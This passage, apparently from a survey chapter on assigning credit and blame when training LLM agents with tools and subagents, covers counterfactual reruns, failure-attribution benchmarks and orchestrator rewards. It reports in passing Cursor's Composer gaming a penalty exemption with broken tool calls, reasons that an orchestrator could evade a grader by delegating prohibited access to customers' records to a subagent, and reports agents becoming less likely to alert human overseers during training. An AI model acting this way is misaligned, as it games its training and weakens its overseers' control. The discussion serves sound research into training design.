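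An action can do harm through other agents' reactions or through the environment. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) separates these two parts of an action's effect. This could help a trainer distinguish a query that misled a subagent from one that overloaded the database.

The same three researchers had earlier asked which ways of dividing blame encourage agents to do better. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) showed that an agent's Shapley share can rise when it improves. Suppose the query tool is right 20 percent of the time, the agent's memory is right 50 percent of the time, and a repaired tool would always be right. An agent that trusts the tool earns 0.2 on average, and its Shapley share of the shortfall is

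½ × (0.5 − 0.2) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.15.

If it sensibly switches to memory, it earns 0.5, but its share becomes

½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

The share rises because an agent that ignores the tool would not benefit if the tool were repaired. A trainer who used Shapley shares as penalties would encourage the agent to keep trusting a tool that is usually wrong.

Blaming the agent only for what it could gain with the tool unchanged would avoid this. That gain falls from 0.3 to 0 when the agent switches. But shares of blame calculated this way needn't add up to the loss. They total 0 for the wrong year with dropped rows, and 2 for the skipped check.

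All of these measures also get harder to compute as episodes grow. An exact Shapley calculation for ten participants needs the reward for 1,024 groups of corrections. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses tree search to look for causes with less computation.

### Rerunning episodes during training

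When current training methods rerun an episode, they mostly replace only the agent's action, not the tool's output, which makes sense because training can't repair the tool. Replacing the tool's output is more useful for labeling logs of past failures.

In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a question-answering agent with prefix-conditioned counterfactual credit. Their system saves the state of the tools before a decision and later restarts from that point twice, once with the action the agent chose and once with an alternative. The same frozen copy of the agent finishes both runs, and the difference D between the final scores estimates the value of the decision.

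The system picks the alternative without looking at the action it will be compared with. Otherwise, a bad action could look good only because the alternative was worse.

Rerunning every decision would take too much computing, so a separate model predicts a credit d for each one, and the system reruns only some of them. If the probability of a rerun is q, the decision's credit is

d + (D − d)/q with a rerun, and d without one.

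For example, suppose the predicted credit is 0.2, the true difference is 1, and a rerun happens a quarter of the time. The credit is 0.2 + 0.8/0.25 = 3.4 with a rerun and 0.2 without, which averages to the correct value of 1. But individual credits as large as 3.4 make training noisier.

Meng and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the agent also identified all the supporting evidence. They gave each method the same number of generated tokens:

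| Training method, 7-billion-parameter model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3% | 29.5% |
| Ordinary training with the same constraints | 51.8% | 31.0% |
| Same access to reruns, but no correction of the predictions | 52.5% | 33.0% |
| Prefix-conditioned counterfactual credit | 56.7% | 36.8% |

The benefit built up over many updates. After a single update from the same starting point and the same reruns, the advantage over a comparable method was 0.12 points on HotpotQA and 0.36 on MuSiQue, too small to distinguish from chance. The method used about 14 percent more computation than ordinary training for the same number of tokens. At the largest computing budget that allowed a comparison on MuSiQue, rerunning decisions chosen uniformly at random worked better than choosing them by this rule.

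Two runs can also end differently for reasons unrelated to the decision under test, because the agent chooses its words partly at random. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) remove much of this noise with a method called TWICE, which records the random numbers behind each word the agent wrote and reuses them after the changed decision. If the decision hardly matters, the agent usually writes the same continuation in both runs, and the difference between their outcomes is zero.

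Reusing the random numbers cut the share of decisions credited in the wrong direction from 21.7 to 6.9 percent. On seven question-answering benchmarks, TWICE raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average score to 42.7 percent, compared with 37.4 for GRPO and 40.3 for a method that reruns episodes with new random numbers. TWICE generated 1.7 times as many tokens as GRPO, but giving GRPO twice its usual number of tokens raised its score only to 38.1 percent.

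Neither experiment included broken tools, and both used search tools that always return the same results for the same query. Surio and colleagues suggest storing the results of less predictable tools, such as web search, so that reruns can reuse them. But this could make a useful retry look pointless after a tool fault. If the system stores a truncated result, an agent that repeats its query will get the same 400 rows again, even when the retry would have worked in real use.

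### Predicting the result instead of rerunning

A trained model can predict what a rerun would show. *TRACER* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one for a narrower problem than assigning blame for faults. Its agent answers business questions at an online retailer, and the agent's tools return so much data that the system has to shorten old results. If it cuts something important, the agent has to call the tool again. TRACER trains a small policy to decide how much of each result to keep and leaves the agent unchanged.

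An outcome model learns from past episodes to predict repeated calls, total tokens and success. For each tool result, TRACER compares the predicted cost C of the chosen cut with the predicted cost of keeping that result in full:

credit = value of the tokens saved − [C(chosen cut) − C(full result)].

This is a difference reward with an obvious default action, which is to keep everything. Suppose a result makes up a fifth of the usual tokens and the policy keeps half of it. With the published settings, the saving adds 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03 to the credit. If the model predicts that the cut will cause one more tool call, which carries a penalty of 0.1, the credit falls to −0.07 (ignoring tokens the extra call uses), and training pushes the policy to keep more of that result.

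Adding this credit to ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of correct answers from 76.2 to 81.0 percent when another model summarized the results, and by 2.2 and 3.5 points with two other ways of shortening them. Lin and colleagues also checked the predictions against real reruns, in which they restored a saved state and kept one result in full. The predicted direction was right 84 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to help training on average, but with about one in six wrong, the predictions would be a poor basis for deciding what caused a particular failure.

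*TACO* (2026) compares the agent's answer just before a tool call with its answer afterwards, which requires neither a restored environment nor an outcome model. The call gets credit if it turned a wrong answer into a right one. But if a broken tool made a right answer wrong, *TACO* would penalize the agent's decision to call it, even if the call was sensible.

### When a rerun isn't possible or can't be trusted

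Some episodes can't be rerun safely because they would send an email or charge a credit card a second time. A live website may also have changed since the first run. Meng and colleagues note that such services need an isolated copy or an emulator that behaves the same way each time. But an emulator built to work reliably may leave out the faults that the trainer wants to study.

Teams of language models that only exchange text are easier to rerun. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that their written record contains everything that affects later steps, so a trainer can return to any point in it. For an agent that uses a database, restoring the text doesn't restore the server load or the dropped connection that caused the fault.

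The computation required is another limit. Trying one alternative at every step of a 100-turn episode and finishing each run would take about 5,000 extra turns if the runs were as long as the original. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of training methods for teams of agents, also notes that such comparisons take more computation as the record gets longer and the number of messages grows.

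A trainer who can't rerun episodes may not be able to work out who was at fault from old logs. Zhang proves that text logs alone may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. Imagine that an agent uses search tool A in half its episodes and tool B in the rest, depending on something the log doesn't record, and always succeeds. Perhaps A would have worked every time, while B would have failed wherever the agent chose A. The reverse is also possible, and the logs would be identical.

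To replace the tool's output, the trainer must also know what the correct output was. That is easy if she broke the tool on purpose and kept the original result. With a silent fault in real use, she first has to find the missing 400 rows. Even with the correct output, the agent may fail for an unrelated reason, such as adding up the wrong column, so one failed rerun doesn't show that the tool worked correctly.

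Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical runs to see how often they disagree. If the agent gets the revenue right in 10 percent of unchanged reruns, and in 15 percent after the trainer restores the missing rows, the missing rows explain little of the failure.

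## How reliably can a failure be traced to one component?

A trainer who doesn't want to penalize an agent for its tools' faults has to identify those faults first, and she can't rerun every episode to find them. The usual alternative is to have a language model read the log of a failed attempt and name the component responsible, which researchers call failure attribution. They have studied it mostly in teams of agents, where the model has to identify which agent made the mistake and at which step. Their results give a rough idea of how well a language model could tell an agent's mistakes from its tools' faults.

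### The Who&When benchmark

Who&When, a benchmark from May 2025, contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents, produced 58 of the logs. A program called CaptainAgent automatically assembled the teams behind the other 126. The tasks are questions that take several steps of searching, reading and calculation.

The annotators labeled each log with one decisive error, identified by agent and step. This is the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The annotators chose it by reading and discussing the logs, without rerunning the tasks.

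Three ways of using a language model as the judge were tested on the benchmark. In the all-at-once method, the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers decisive. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the error and repeats this with that half until one step is left. The highest accuracy was 53.5 percent for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2 percent for identifying the step.

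### Higher scores in 2026

The best scores on the same logs have risen a lot since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduced EMFA, which works backward from the wrong answer. It maps which steps used information from which earlier ones and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. This narrows the possible causes to at most four candidates. A language model then estimates whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed.

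| Method | Agent, Magentic-One logs | Step, Magentic-One logs | Agent, CaptainAgent logs | Step, CaptainAgent logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| All-at-once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Step-by-step | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Binary search | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |
| CHIEF, an earlier 2026 method | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

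EMFA identifies the right agent in about 69 percent of the 184 logs and the right step in about 45 percent. Most of the improvement seems to come from the method rather than the underlying model, since EMFA did best with GPT-4o, an old model.

Small differences in the table mean little. EMFA found the right step in only two more of the 58 Magentic-One logs than CHIEF did. Published scores may also be hard to reproduce. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reran CHIEF on half of the logs and found the right step in 14.9 percent of Magentic-One logs and 25.9 percent of CaptainAgent logs, far below CHIEF's published scores. The paper's own method, SOAP, reached 34.5 and 47.6 percent on the same logs, close to EMFA's level.

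The step is hard to find partly because the consequences of an error often look worse than the error itself. In one log that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. It then spends many steps trying to recover, and a judge that scores each step separately tends to choose one of those later steps. A silent tool fault would create the same difficulty, because the agent's later confusion would look more like an error than 400 tidy rows.

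Judges trace failures more accurately when they can see what each agent saw. Who&When records mainly what the agents wrote, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this isn't enough for reliable attribution in at least 21 percent of the benchmark's cases. They built another benchmark, TraceElephant, from complete records of 220 failed runs. Adding each agent's inputs and the system's configuration raised the judge's accuracy from 54 to 66 percent in identifying the agent at fault and from 17 to 30 percent in identifying the step. Letting the judge rerun parts of the task raised accuracy on the step to 33 percent. A trainer normally has all of this information, along with the correct answer, which the judge also had in these tests.

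### The first error or the last chance

Chen and colleagues also define the responsible step differently. In Who&When, it is the first error whose correction would have made the task succeed, whereas in TraceElephant it is the step at which failure became inevitable, taking into account which component was supposed to catch which mistakes.

Suppose a research agent invents a fact at step 3, and another agent copies it into a draft at step 4. At step 5, a verifier meant to catch invented facts approves the draft. The first-error convention assigns the failure to the research agent at step 3, while the last-chance convention assigns it to the verifier at step 5, because the task could still have succeeded until then.

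The last-chance convention depends heavily on the agents' assigned roles. Almost any agent could in principle notice an earlier mistake, so without roles, most failures would remain avoidable until the final answer. If a trainer turns either convention's labels directly into penalties, the agent that isn't blamed has no reason to change, whether that is the research agent inventing facts or the verifier failing to check them.

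Suppose a database silently drops half the rows at step 3, before any agent has made an error. Who&When has no label for the database, because every step belongs to an agent. The last-chance convention still gives a sensible answer if the verifier was supposed to compare row counts. Applying it is close to asking who should have checked, but it takes the verifier's duties as given and doesn't weigh the burden of a check against the loss it would prevent.

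Some failures have no step that made them inevitable. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) searched 596 failed customer-service runs for the first database change that made success impossible. They found one in only 11.1 percent. In the rest, the agent gave up while success was still possible, and the convention was to label the point where it gave up, usually near the end of the run, as the failure.

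A judge can score well on such labels without understanding the failures. On three of Naagarajan and Streif's sets of failures, a rule that always named the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time. Fixed-position rules do much worse on Who&When, where always naming the first step is right in 16 percent of CaptainAgent logs and always naming the last is right in 12 percent of Magentic-One logs. EMFA's scores are well above both figures.

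### Labels from reruns and injected errors

Expert labels take a long time to produce. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated more than 2,000 labeled logs automatically, using two methods. For a failed run, a model given the right answer corrects one action at a time, starting with the first, and the system continues from each correction. The first action whose correction leads to success is labeled as the cause of the failure. For a successful run, they corrupt one of the agents' actions and keep the resulting log if the task then fails.

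A search for the step that caused a failure can stop too early, because a rerun may succeed by luck. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests diagnoses by replaying runs, cites a dataset on which rerunning without guidance repaired 6.9 percent of failures. If rerunning from each of ten harmless steps had that same chance of succeeding by luck, the search would stop at one of them about half the time.

A model that knows the correct answer could blame an agent's sound action for a tool fault. For example, if it knows the revenue is $2.4 million, it might replace the agent's correct query with two smaller ones that stay under the tool's 400-row limit. The rerun would succeed, and the original query would be labeled as the cause of the failure, although the agent had no reason to split it.

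The cause of a failure is much clearer when the error was injected deliberately. *Who&When Pro*, a larger successor to the original benchmark, has 12,326 failed runs. Each was made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then introducing an error. *ReCast* (2026), which trains an attribution model on part of this data, says the benchmark keeps an injected error only if it changes the outcome from success to failure. But artificial errors may be easier to spot than the ones agents make on their own.

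Zhang and colleagues used their logs to train an 8-billion-parameter model to identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. Liao and colleagues report that, on Who&When, the model identified the correct step in 21 percent of Magentic-One logs and 37 percent of CaptainAgent logs. Every label in its training data refers to an agent's action, so the model was never trained to attribute a failure to a tool.

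### Several culprits, and annotators who disagree

Naming one agent and one step is a poor way to explain a failure with several causes. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) define the answer as a list of faulty agents, with the faulty steps and kinds of error for each. Their model represents each step together with what came before it, what came after it, and what the same agent did elsewhere.

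On Aegis-Bench, where a run can have several faulty agents, ASCon scored 86 out of 100 for finding the faulty agents, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. It scored only 32 for matching each faulty agent with the right kind of error. A trainer deciding on a penalty needs to know what went wrong as well as which agent was involved, because a query agent that ignored a warning calls for different treatment from one that received bad data.

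Jiang and colleagues also tested ASCon on finding the single agent and step responsible for a failure. It found the right step in 63 percent of logs like those it was trained on and, without further training, in 20 percent of Who&When logs. It was more useful as an aid to a larger model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the right step in 22 percent of Who&When logs by itself and in 43 percent when given ASCon's predictions.

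People disagree about these labels too. Before annotators discussed their answers, Chen and colleagues measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, by In, Kim and colleagues (2026), reports much more disagreement. Three experts read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16 percent, two marked 28 percent, and only one marked 56 percent. Some of the disagreement is about strategy. One expert may think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another finds it acceptable to start by writing code. The experts could also mark as many steps as they liked, which leaves more room for disagreement than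 choosing one.

In and colleagues argue that language models are better at attribution than the Who&When benchmark suggests, because it counts reasonable answers as wrong. Every model did better than chance when they compared its ranking of suspicious steps with the experts' combined ranking. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't help a trainer much. If competent experts can't agree on which step was wrong, a large penalty on any one step is hard to justify. Having experts review every episode is also impractical, since each Magentic-One log took an expert about 31 minutes. At that rate, 1,000 episodes would take more than 500 hours.

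### What wrong attributions would teach the agent

None of these benchmarks measures how often a judge confuses an agent's error with a tool's fault, because their labels identify only agents or parts of agents. Suppose, optimistically, that a judge gets this distinction right 90 percent of the time, and that tools cause 10 of every 100 failures. The judge would excuse 9 of the 10 tool faults, but it would also excuse 9 of the agent's 90 errors, so half of the failures it excused would be the agent's own.

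Excusing some of the agent's errors weakens its reason to be careful but may not remove it. In the revenue example, counting the rows raises the expected reward by 0.04 before a 0.02 penalty. Counting stops being worthwhile only if the judge wrongly excuses more than half of the failures that it would have prevented.

The larger danger is that the judge's mistakes follow a pattern the agent can learn. If the judge excuses one kind of carelessness more often than another, training makes that kind more common, and the judge becomes less accurate. Cursor's Composer learned to make broken tool calls for a similar reason, although a fixed rule, rather than a judge, exempted those calls from penalty.

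Penalizing the agent for tool faults mostly adds noise if the penalties are random, but they probably won't be. A judge can easily recognize a timeout but may miss a truncated result. If it excuses every timeout but never a truncation, the agent will learn to prefer a database that times out on 20 percent of calls to one that silently truncates results on 5 percent, much as it preferred the heavy query once training dropped the timeouts.

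Imperfect attribution of steps can still be better than none. In a ten-step episode with one mistake, GRPO spreads the penalty evenly, so only a tenth of it falls on the mistake. If the whole penalty went to the step a judge picked, and the judge was right 45 percent of the time, the mistake would get 45 percent of the penalty on average. If the judge's errors were random, each of the nine sound steps would get about 6 percent, less than under GRPO. But if all its errors fell on a retry after the mistake, the retry would get 55 percent, and training would discourage recovering from the mistake more than making it. This risk makes ECHO's 10 percent limit on its judge's estimated error rate a sensible precaution, although that judge has a somewhat different task.

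### A diagnosis can be useful without being fair

An engineer repairing a system can use a much less reliable diagnosis than training requires, because a wrong suggestion may waste an attempt but doesn't change the model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues gave their model's feedback to existing multi-agent systems, whose performance rose by 4.8 to 14.2 percent. SOAP ranks all the steps from most to least suspicious, so an engineer can check the first few instead of relying on a single answer.

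The best component to change may also not be the one that made the mistake. *ReplayRCA* gives a diagnosis credit if acting on it fixes the run, whether or not the diagnosis names the earliest cause. In the revenue task, an engineer could fix the report either by raising the database's row limit or by having the agent always request a row count. She could choose the row count because it is quicker to add. That choice alone wouldn't be a reason to penalize the agent for the failed episode, in which it may have had no sign that rows were missing.

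## Should an orchestrating agent answer for its subagents?

An orchestrator is an agent that divides its task among subagents, which are other language models. It depends on them much as it depends on a database, but the trainer can train them too. Suppose an orchestrator splits the 800 orders in the revenue task between two subagents. Subagent A correctly reports $1.1 million for its half. Subagent B reports $1.5 million for the other half, when the right figure is $1.3 million, and the orchestrator adds the two and reports $2.6 million. The trainer has to decide whether B's mistake should count against B, the orchestrator, or both.

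### What makes a subagent different from a database

The orchestrator writes the subagent's instructions in ordinary language, and the subagent has to interpret them. If the orchestrator never told B to leave out canceled orders, the instructions may have caused the extra $200,000. A badly written database query can also return the wrong rows, but a database follows fixed rules, while a subagent chooses its own steps and may call other tools that fail.

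The two models also see different things. A subagent often gets only its instructions, and the orchestrator gets only a short report back. B can't know what the user asked for unless the orchestrator passes it on. If B's query times out and B doesn't mention it, the orchestrator can't know that either. By contrast, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained teams in which every agent can read its teammates' complete logs, so an orchestrator there has less excuse for missing a subagent's mistake.

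The orchestrator and its subagents may be the same model with different instructions. Training that makes a subagent's actions less likely then changes the orchestrator too, and the trainer can't fully separate the two effects.

### Freezing the subagents

One solution is to treat subagents as ordinary tools. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes an orchestrator that learns to create subagents and run them in parallel. The subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model. Training updates only the orchestrator and treats the subagents' reports as part of the environment, like rows returned by a database.

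Kimi Team gives two reasons for this choice. The final answer is a poor guide to each subagent's work, because a subagent can fail at its task even when the answer is correct, or do it well when the answer is wrong. Training the orchestrator and subagents together can also be unstable.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf.

The first part, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. Without it, the orchestrator may keep doing everything itself, which Kimi Team calls serial collapse, and never learn whether delegation works. But this reward encourages the orchestrator to create many subagents without dividing the work sensibly ("spurious parallelism"). The middle part, r_finish, therefore rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The last part, r_perf, measures the quality of the final result.

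An orchestrator could still collect both bonuses by handing out trivial subtasks that always finish. Kimi Team gradually reduced the bonus weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero so that only the result counted by the end of training.

The developers also capped the number of "critical steps" in each episode, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the longest-running subagent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step and three parallel subagents take 10, 12 and 30, the total is 31 critical steps. Adding an idle subagent leaves the total at 31, while splitting the longest job into two parallel 15-step jobs cuts it to 16.

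Even when the subagents are frozen, training penalizes the orchestrator for their failures. If B adds up its orders wrongly, r_perf falls, which penalizes everything the orchestrator wrote, including its instructions. The effects of subagents' random mistakes should roughly cancel out over many attempts, as those of random outages do, but if vague instructions lead to more mistakes, training favors clearer ones.

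On searches that cover many sources, the trained system scored 79.0 percent on a measure of correct items found, while a single agent scored 72.8 percent. The trained system also finished up to 4.5 times faster. These results support using a team, but they don't test whether freezing the subagents was better than training them.

### Training the subagents too

In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained an orchestrator and a subagent as separate models. The subagent's reward was 0.1 for a valid format, 0.4 if the orchestrator's final answer was correct, and up to 0.5 for the quality of its own work, as judged by a language model. In the revenue example, A would earn 0.6 for good work in a failed attempt, and B would earn 0.1 if the judge gave its work no credit. More weight on the final answer would penalize good subagents for other agents' mistakes, while more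 weight on the judge's opinion would encourage work that looks good but doesn't help.

On all three of the researchers' benchmarks, training both models worked better than training only the orchestrator. During training, the orchestrator-only setup earned higher rewards than a single agent.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, used one shared model for both roles and a stricter way of dividing credit, called LEAD-RL. The orchestrator always gets the team's full advantage. For each subagent, a judge reads the instructions, the report, the tool outputs and the correct answer, but not the orchestrator's final answer. It labels the report helpful, neutral or harmful, and the label decides whether the subagent shares the team's advantage:

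| Judge's label | Team succeeds (advantage +1) | Team fails (advantage −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

Training then scales these values by a weight and by the number of subagents with nonzero credit. In the failed revenue report, A would get 0 instead of −1. If the orchestrator had caught B's error and reported the right total, B would get 0 instead of +1. If the judge is less than 80 percent confident in a label, the label becomes neutral.

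The researchers compared this with simpler rules on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions:

| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Orchestrator only | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| Everyone shares the team's advantage | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
| LEAD-RL | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

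The differences in accuracy are small. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so sampling error alone is a little over one point for each score. The reduction in steps is more striking. The figures for helpful and harmful reports are weaker evidence because LEAD-RL trained the model on the same kind of judgment.

Training only the orchestrator helped in Hong and colleagues' experiment but not in Wu and colleagues', perhaps because the models had different starting points. Before this training, Hong and colleagues' model had mainly learned the answer format from easy questions, while Wu and colleagues' model already answered nearly three-quarters of the test questions correctly.

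LEAD-RL's judge is given the correct answer, so it has the kind of hindsight that ECHO is designed to avoid. If a database silently dropped half the rows from a subagent's query, the judge could label the subagent's report harmful even though the subagent had no sign of a fault.

Zarov and colleagues offer evidence that separate credit isn't always necessary. In their teams, one 120-billion-parameter model plays a "CEO" and up to eight specialists, and every token gets the same team-wide advantage. Average scores on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent during training. The researchers didn't report a version with individual credit in that comparison, so it shows that shared credit can work, but not that it works best. *MoRSE* (2026), which used a much smaller model, reports that training became unstable when ordinary GRPO over merged attempts replaced credit that accounted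 for how each attempt routed its work. So Kimi Team's worry about instability seems reasonable, but it doesn't apply in every case.

### Choosing subagents and listening to them

Credit can also guide which subagents a system uses, without training any of them. *BOAD* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) searched for good subagent designs for repairing software. A useless subagent can have a high success rate if it usually works alongside strong ones, so a language model instead read each finished attempt and decided whether each subagent had helped, even if the attempt failed.

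On 300 recent software issues, a team of the two designs with the best helpfulness scores solved 20.0 percent, compared with 15.3 percent for the two with the best success rates. With three designs, the figures were 16.3 and 11.3 percent. Each gap is only about 15 issues, but the team chosen by helpfulness scores did better both times.

In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a subagent can pause in the middle of its work and request a clearer task, another tool or more steps from the orchestrator. During training, a model decides whether the orchestrator's earlier decision caused the problem. An unclear task counts against the orchestrator, but a request made necessary by a change in the user's requirements does not. By the same logic, the orchestrator should answer for failing to provide a tool, but not for an unpredictable outage after the work began.

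The method adds a note about the problem to the orchestrator's original context, checks what the same model would do with that note, and trains the orchestrator to act that way without it. It uses this correction instead of subtracting a penalty, and it keeps the final reward.

| Training of a 9-billion-parameter orchestrator | GAIA | GAIA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 72.4% | 43.8% |
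| Final reward, no feedback from subagents | 76.1% | 46.1% |
| Feedback from subagents, no final reward | 75.8% | 46.1% |
| Both | 77.9% | 49.2% |

GAIA tests general research tasks, and GAIA2 adds events that change the task while the agent is working. The two signals seem to help about equally. In a separate test, Feng and colleagues randomly took tools away from subagents mid-task. With the complaint system, the team of agents recovered in 92 percent of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps.

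The experiment didn't train the subagents' models, so they couldn't learn to complain unfairly. If a trainer also rewarded subagents for avoiding blame, they might learn to call every difficult task unclear.

### Did the subagent help at all?

Before dividing blame for a subagent's work, a trainer might ask whether the orchestrator should have created the subagent in the first place. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* argues that ordinary training records can't generally answer this. The quantity of interest is

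E[R | history, subagent created] − E[R | history, no subagent created],

where R is the final reward and the history is the same in both terms. Each attempt contains only one of the two choices. Suppose an orchestrator succeeds in 50 percent of attempts when it delegates and 80 percent when it doesn't. Delegation may be harmful, or the orchestrator may delegate mainly when a task is hard.

GRPO helps a little, because some attempts at a task may begin with delegation while others don't, and these first decisions can be compared because they share the same history. Later decisions rarely share a history. Rerunning the episode from the moment of delegation would allow the same comparison for them, but it would take more computation. As of May 2026, the survey had found no training method that estimated the value of the option the agent didn't choose when deciding whether to delegate.

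Researchers can more easily measure whether delegation helps on average. Before Wu and colleagues trained one model, it answered 59.0 percent of BrowseComp questions correctly without subagents and 58.0 percent with them. After training, the figures were 66.5 and 73.5 percent. The model apparently had to learn to delegate before subagents helped.

Part of the benefit may come from doing more work. When Zarov and colleagues let a single agent write as many tokens as a whole team, it achieved about four-fifths of the team's average gain, though they estimated that it took about three times as long.

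### Free riding with a shared reward

Economists have a well-known reason to expect trouble when a group shares one outcome. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analyzed partners who each choose how hard to work, can't observe one another's effort, and divide what they produce. Let x be the value of their output and sᵢ(x) partner i's share. Each partner bears the whole burden of his own effort, so he works the right amount only if he also receives the whole value of what that effort adds:

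sᵢ′(x) = 1 for every partner.

But if the shares always add up to the output, then

Σ sᵢ′(x) = 1.

With two or more partners, the conditions can't both hold, so at least one partner has too little reason to work. Holmström's solution was to bring in an outsider who does none of the work but can make up the difference, for example by paying bonuses when the output reaches the right level and keeping the output when it falls short.

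A trainer can give every agent the team's full reward more easily than a business can, because rewards in training aren't money and don't have to be divided. Suppose one of five agents can make an extra search that raises the team's chance of success by 5 percentage points but carries a penalty of 0.02 for that agent. If every agent receives the full reward of 1 when the team succeeds, the search is worth 0.05 to that agent, which is more than the penalty, so it has a reason to search. If the five agents split the reward equally, the search is worth only 0.01, which is less than the penalty. Holmström's result is therefore a reason not to divide the reward, but it isn't a reason to avoid giving every agent the full amount.

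Agents trained with a shared reward sometimes stop contributing. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an older version called the lazy-agent problem. Once one agent has learned something useful, a second agent's experiments may spoil the result, so training discourages the second agent from trying anything.

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) observed similar behavior in language models. One agent planned the solution to a mathematics problem and another carried out the reasoning. After training with a shared reward, the reasoning agent often wrote nothing or copied the planner. They measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to that agent's text and checking how much the next step changed. The reasoning agent's influence fell substantially during training, while the system's score on 500 problems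 fell by only three problems, from 75.0 to 74.4 percent.

This is clear evidence of lazy agents but weak evidence for Holmström's explanation. Both roles used the same model, so neither had a separate incentive to save effort. Zhang and colleagues mainly blame the training formula for dividing each episode's update by its number of turns. This gave each turn in a shorter episode more influence, and episodes with a lazy agent tended to be shorter. Removing the division reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

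### What the orchestrator should answer for

The best argument for holding the orchestrator responsible is that it alone can choose the subagents, write their instructions and decide whether to believe their reports. Xu and colleagues observed that, in a minority of cases, a single agent solved a software issue that the team failed to solve because the orchestrator had accepted a subagent's wrong output as fact. An orchestrator that loses reward for such failures has a reason to check reports, under the same conditions that give an agent a reason to check a database.

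The drawback of holding an orchestrator responsible for its subagents is noise, which grows with the number of subagents just as it does with the number of tool calls. An orchestrator that gives perfect instructions might still fail often and learn to delegate less, which would be a mistake if better subagents are about to replace the current ones.

More seriously, if the trainer excuses the orchestrator by removing every attempt in which a subagent made a mistake, delegation looks better than it is, just as the heavy query did once training dropped its timeouts. The orchestrator could so learn to delegate work it would do better itself. For subagents, this danger is mostly an inference from incentives, although Cursor's Composer did learn to exploit a similar exemption.

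The same reasoning applies to prohibited work. If a grader penalizes the orchestrator for opening customers' private records but inspects only the orchestrator's own actions, the orchestrator might tell a subagent to "find the missing totals however you can," and the subagent might open the same records without a penalty. This is also an argument about incentives, and none of these training experiments tested it. The obvious precaution is to apply the prohibition to everything the team does, much as the law makes employers answer for their employees, and then to examine whether the orchestrator's instructions invited any violation.

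In related tests by Zarov and colleagues, agents almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves throughout training. In one scenario, at least 99 percent refused to sign a falsified safety report. But in two of three scenarios, involving a takeover and a cyberattack, they became less likely to report the problem to human overseers. The researchers suspect this happened because training never rewarded such reports, although their experiments don't isolate the cause.

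Training can hold the orchestrator responsible without penalizing every subagent for the same failure. LEAD-RL spares subagents whose reports were helpful and leaves the orchestrator's penalty unchanged. In the revenue example, A would avoid a penalty for its correct work, and the orchestrator would still have a reason to question B's $1.5 million.

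## What do agents learn from deliberately broken tools?

A trainer who deliberately breaks a tool knows what caused the failure. She also knows which call went wrong, what the tool would otherwise have returned, and whether the agent had another way to finish the task. She can therefore reward the agent for responding well to the fault, regardless of who caused it. Several research teams have built training methods on this idea. The right response depends on the fault, and the hardest case to reward is when the agent can only stop and admit that it failed.

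### Retry, switch or stop

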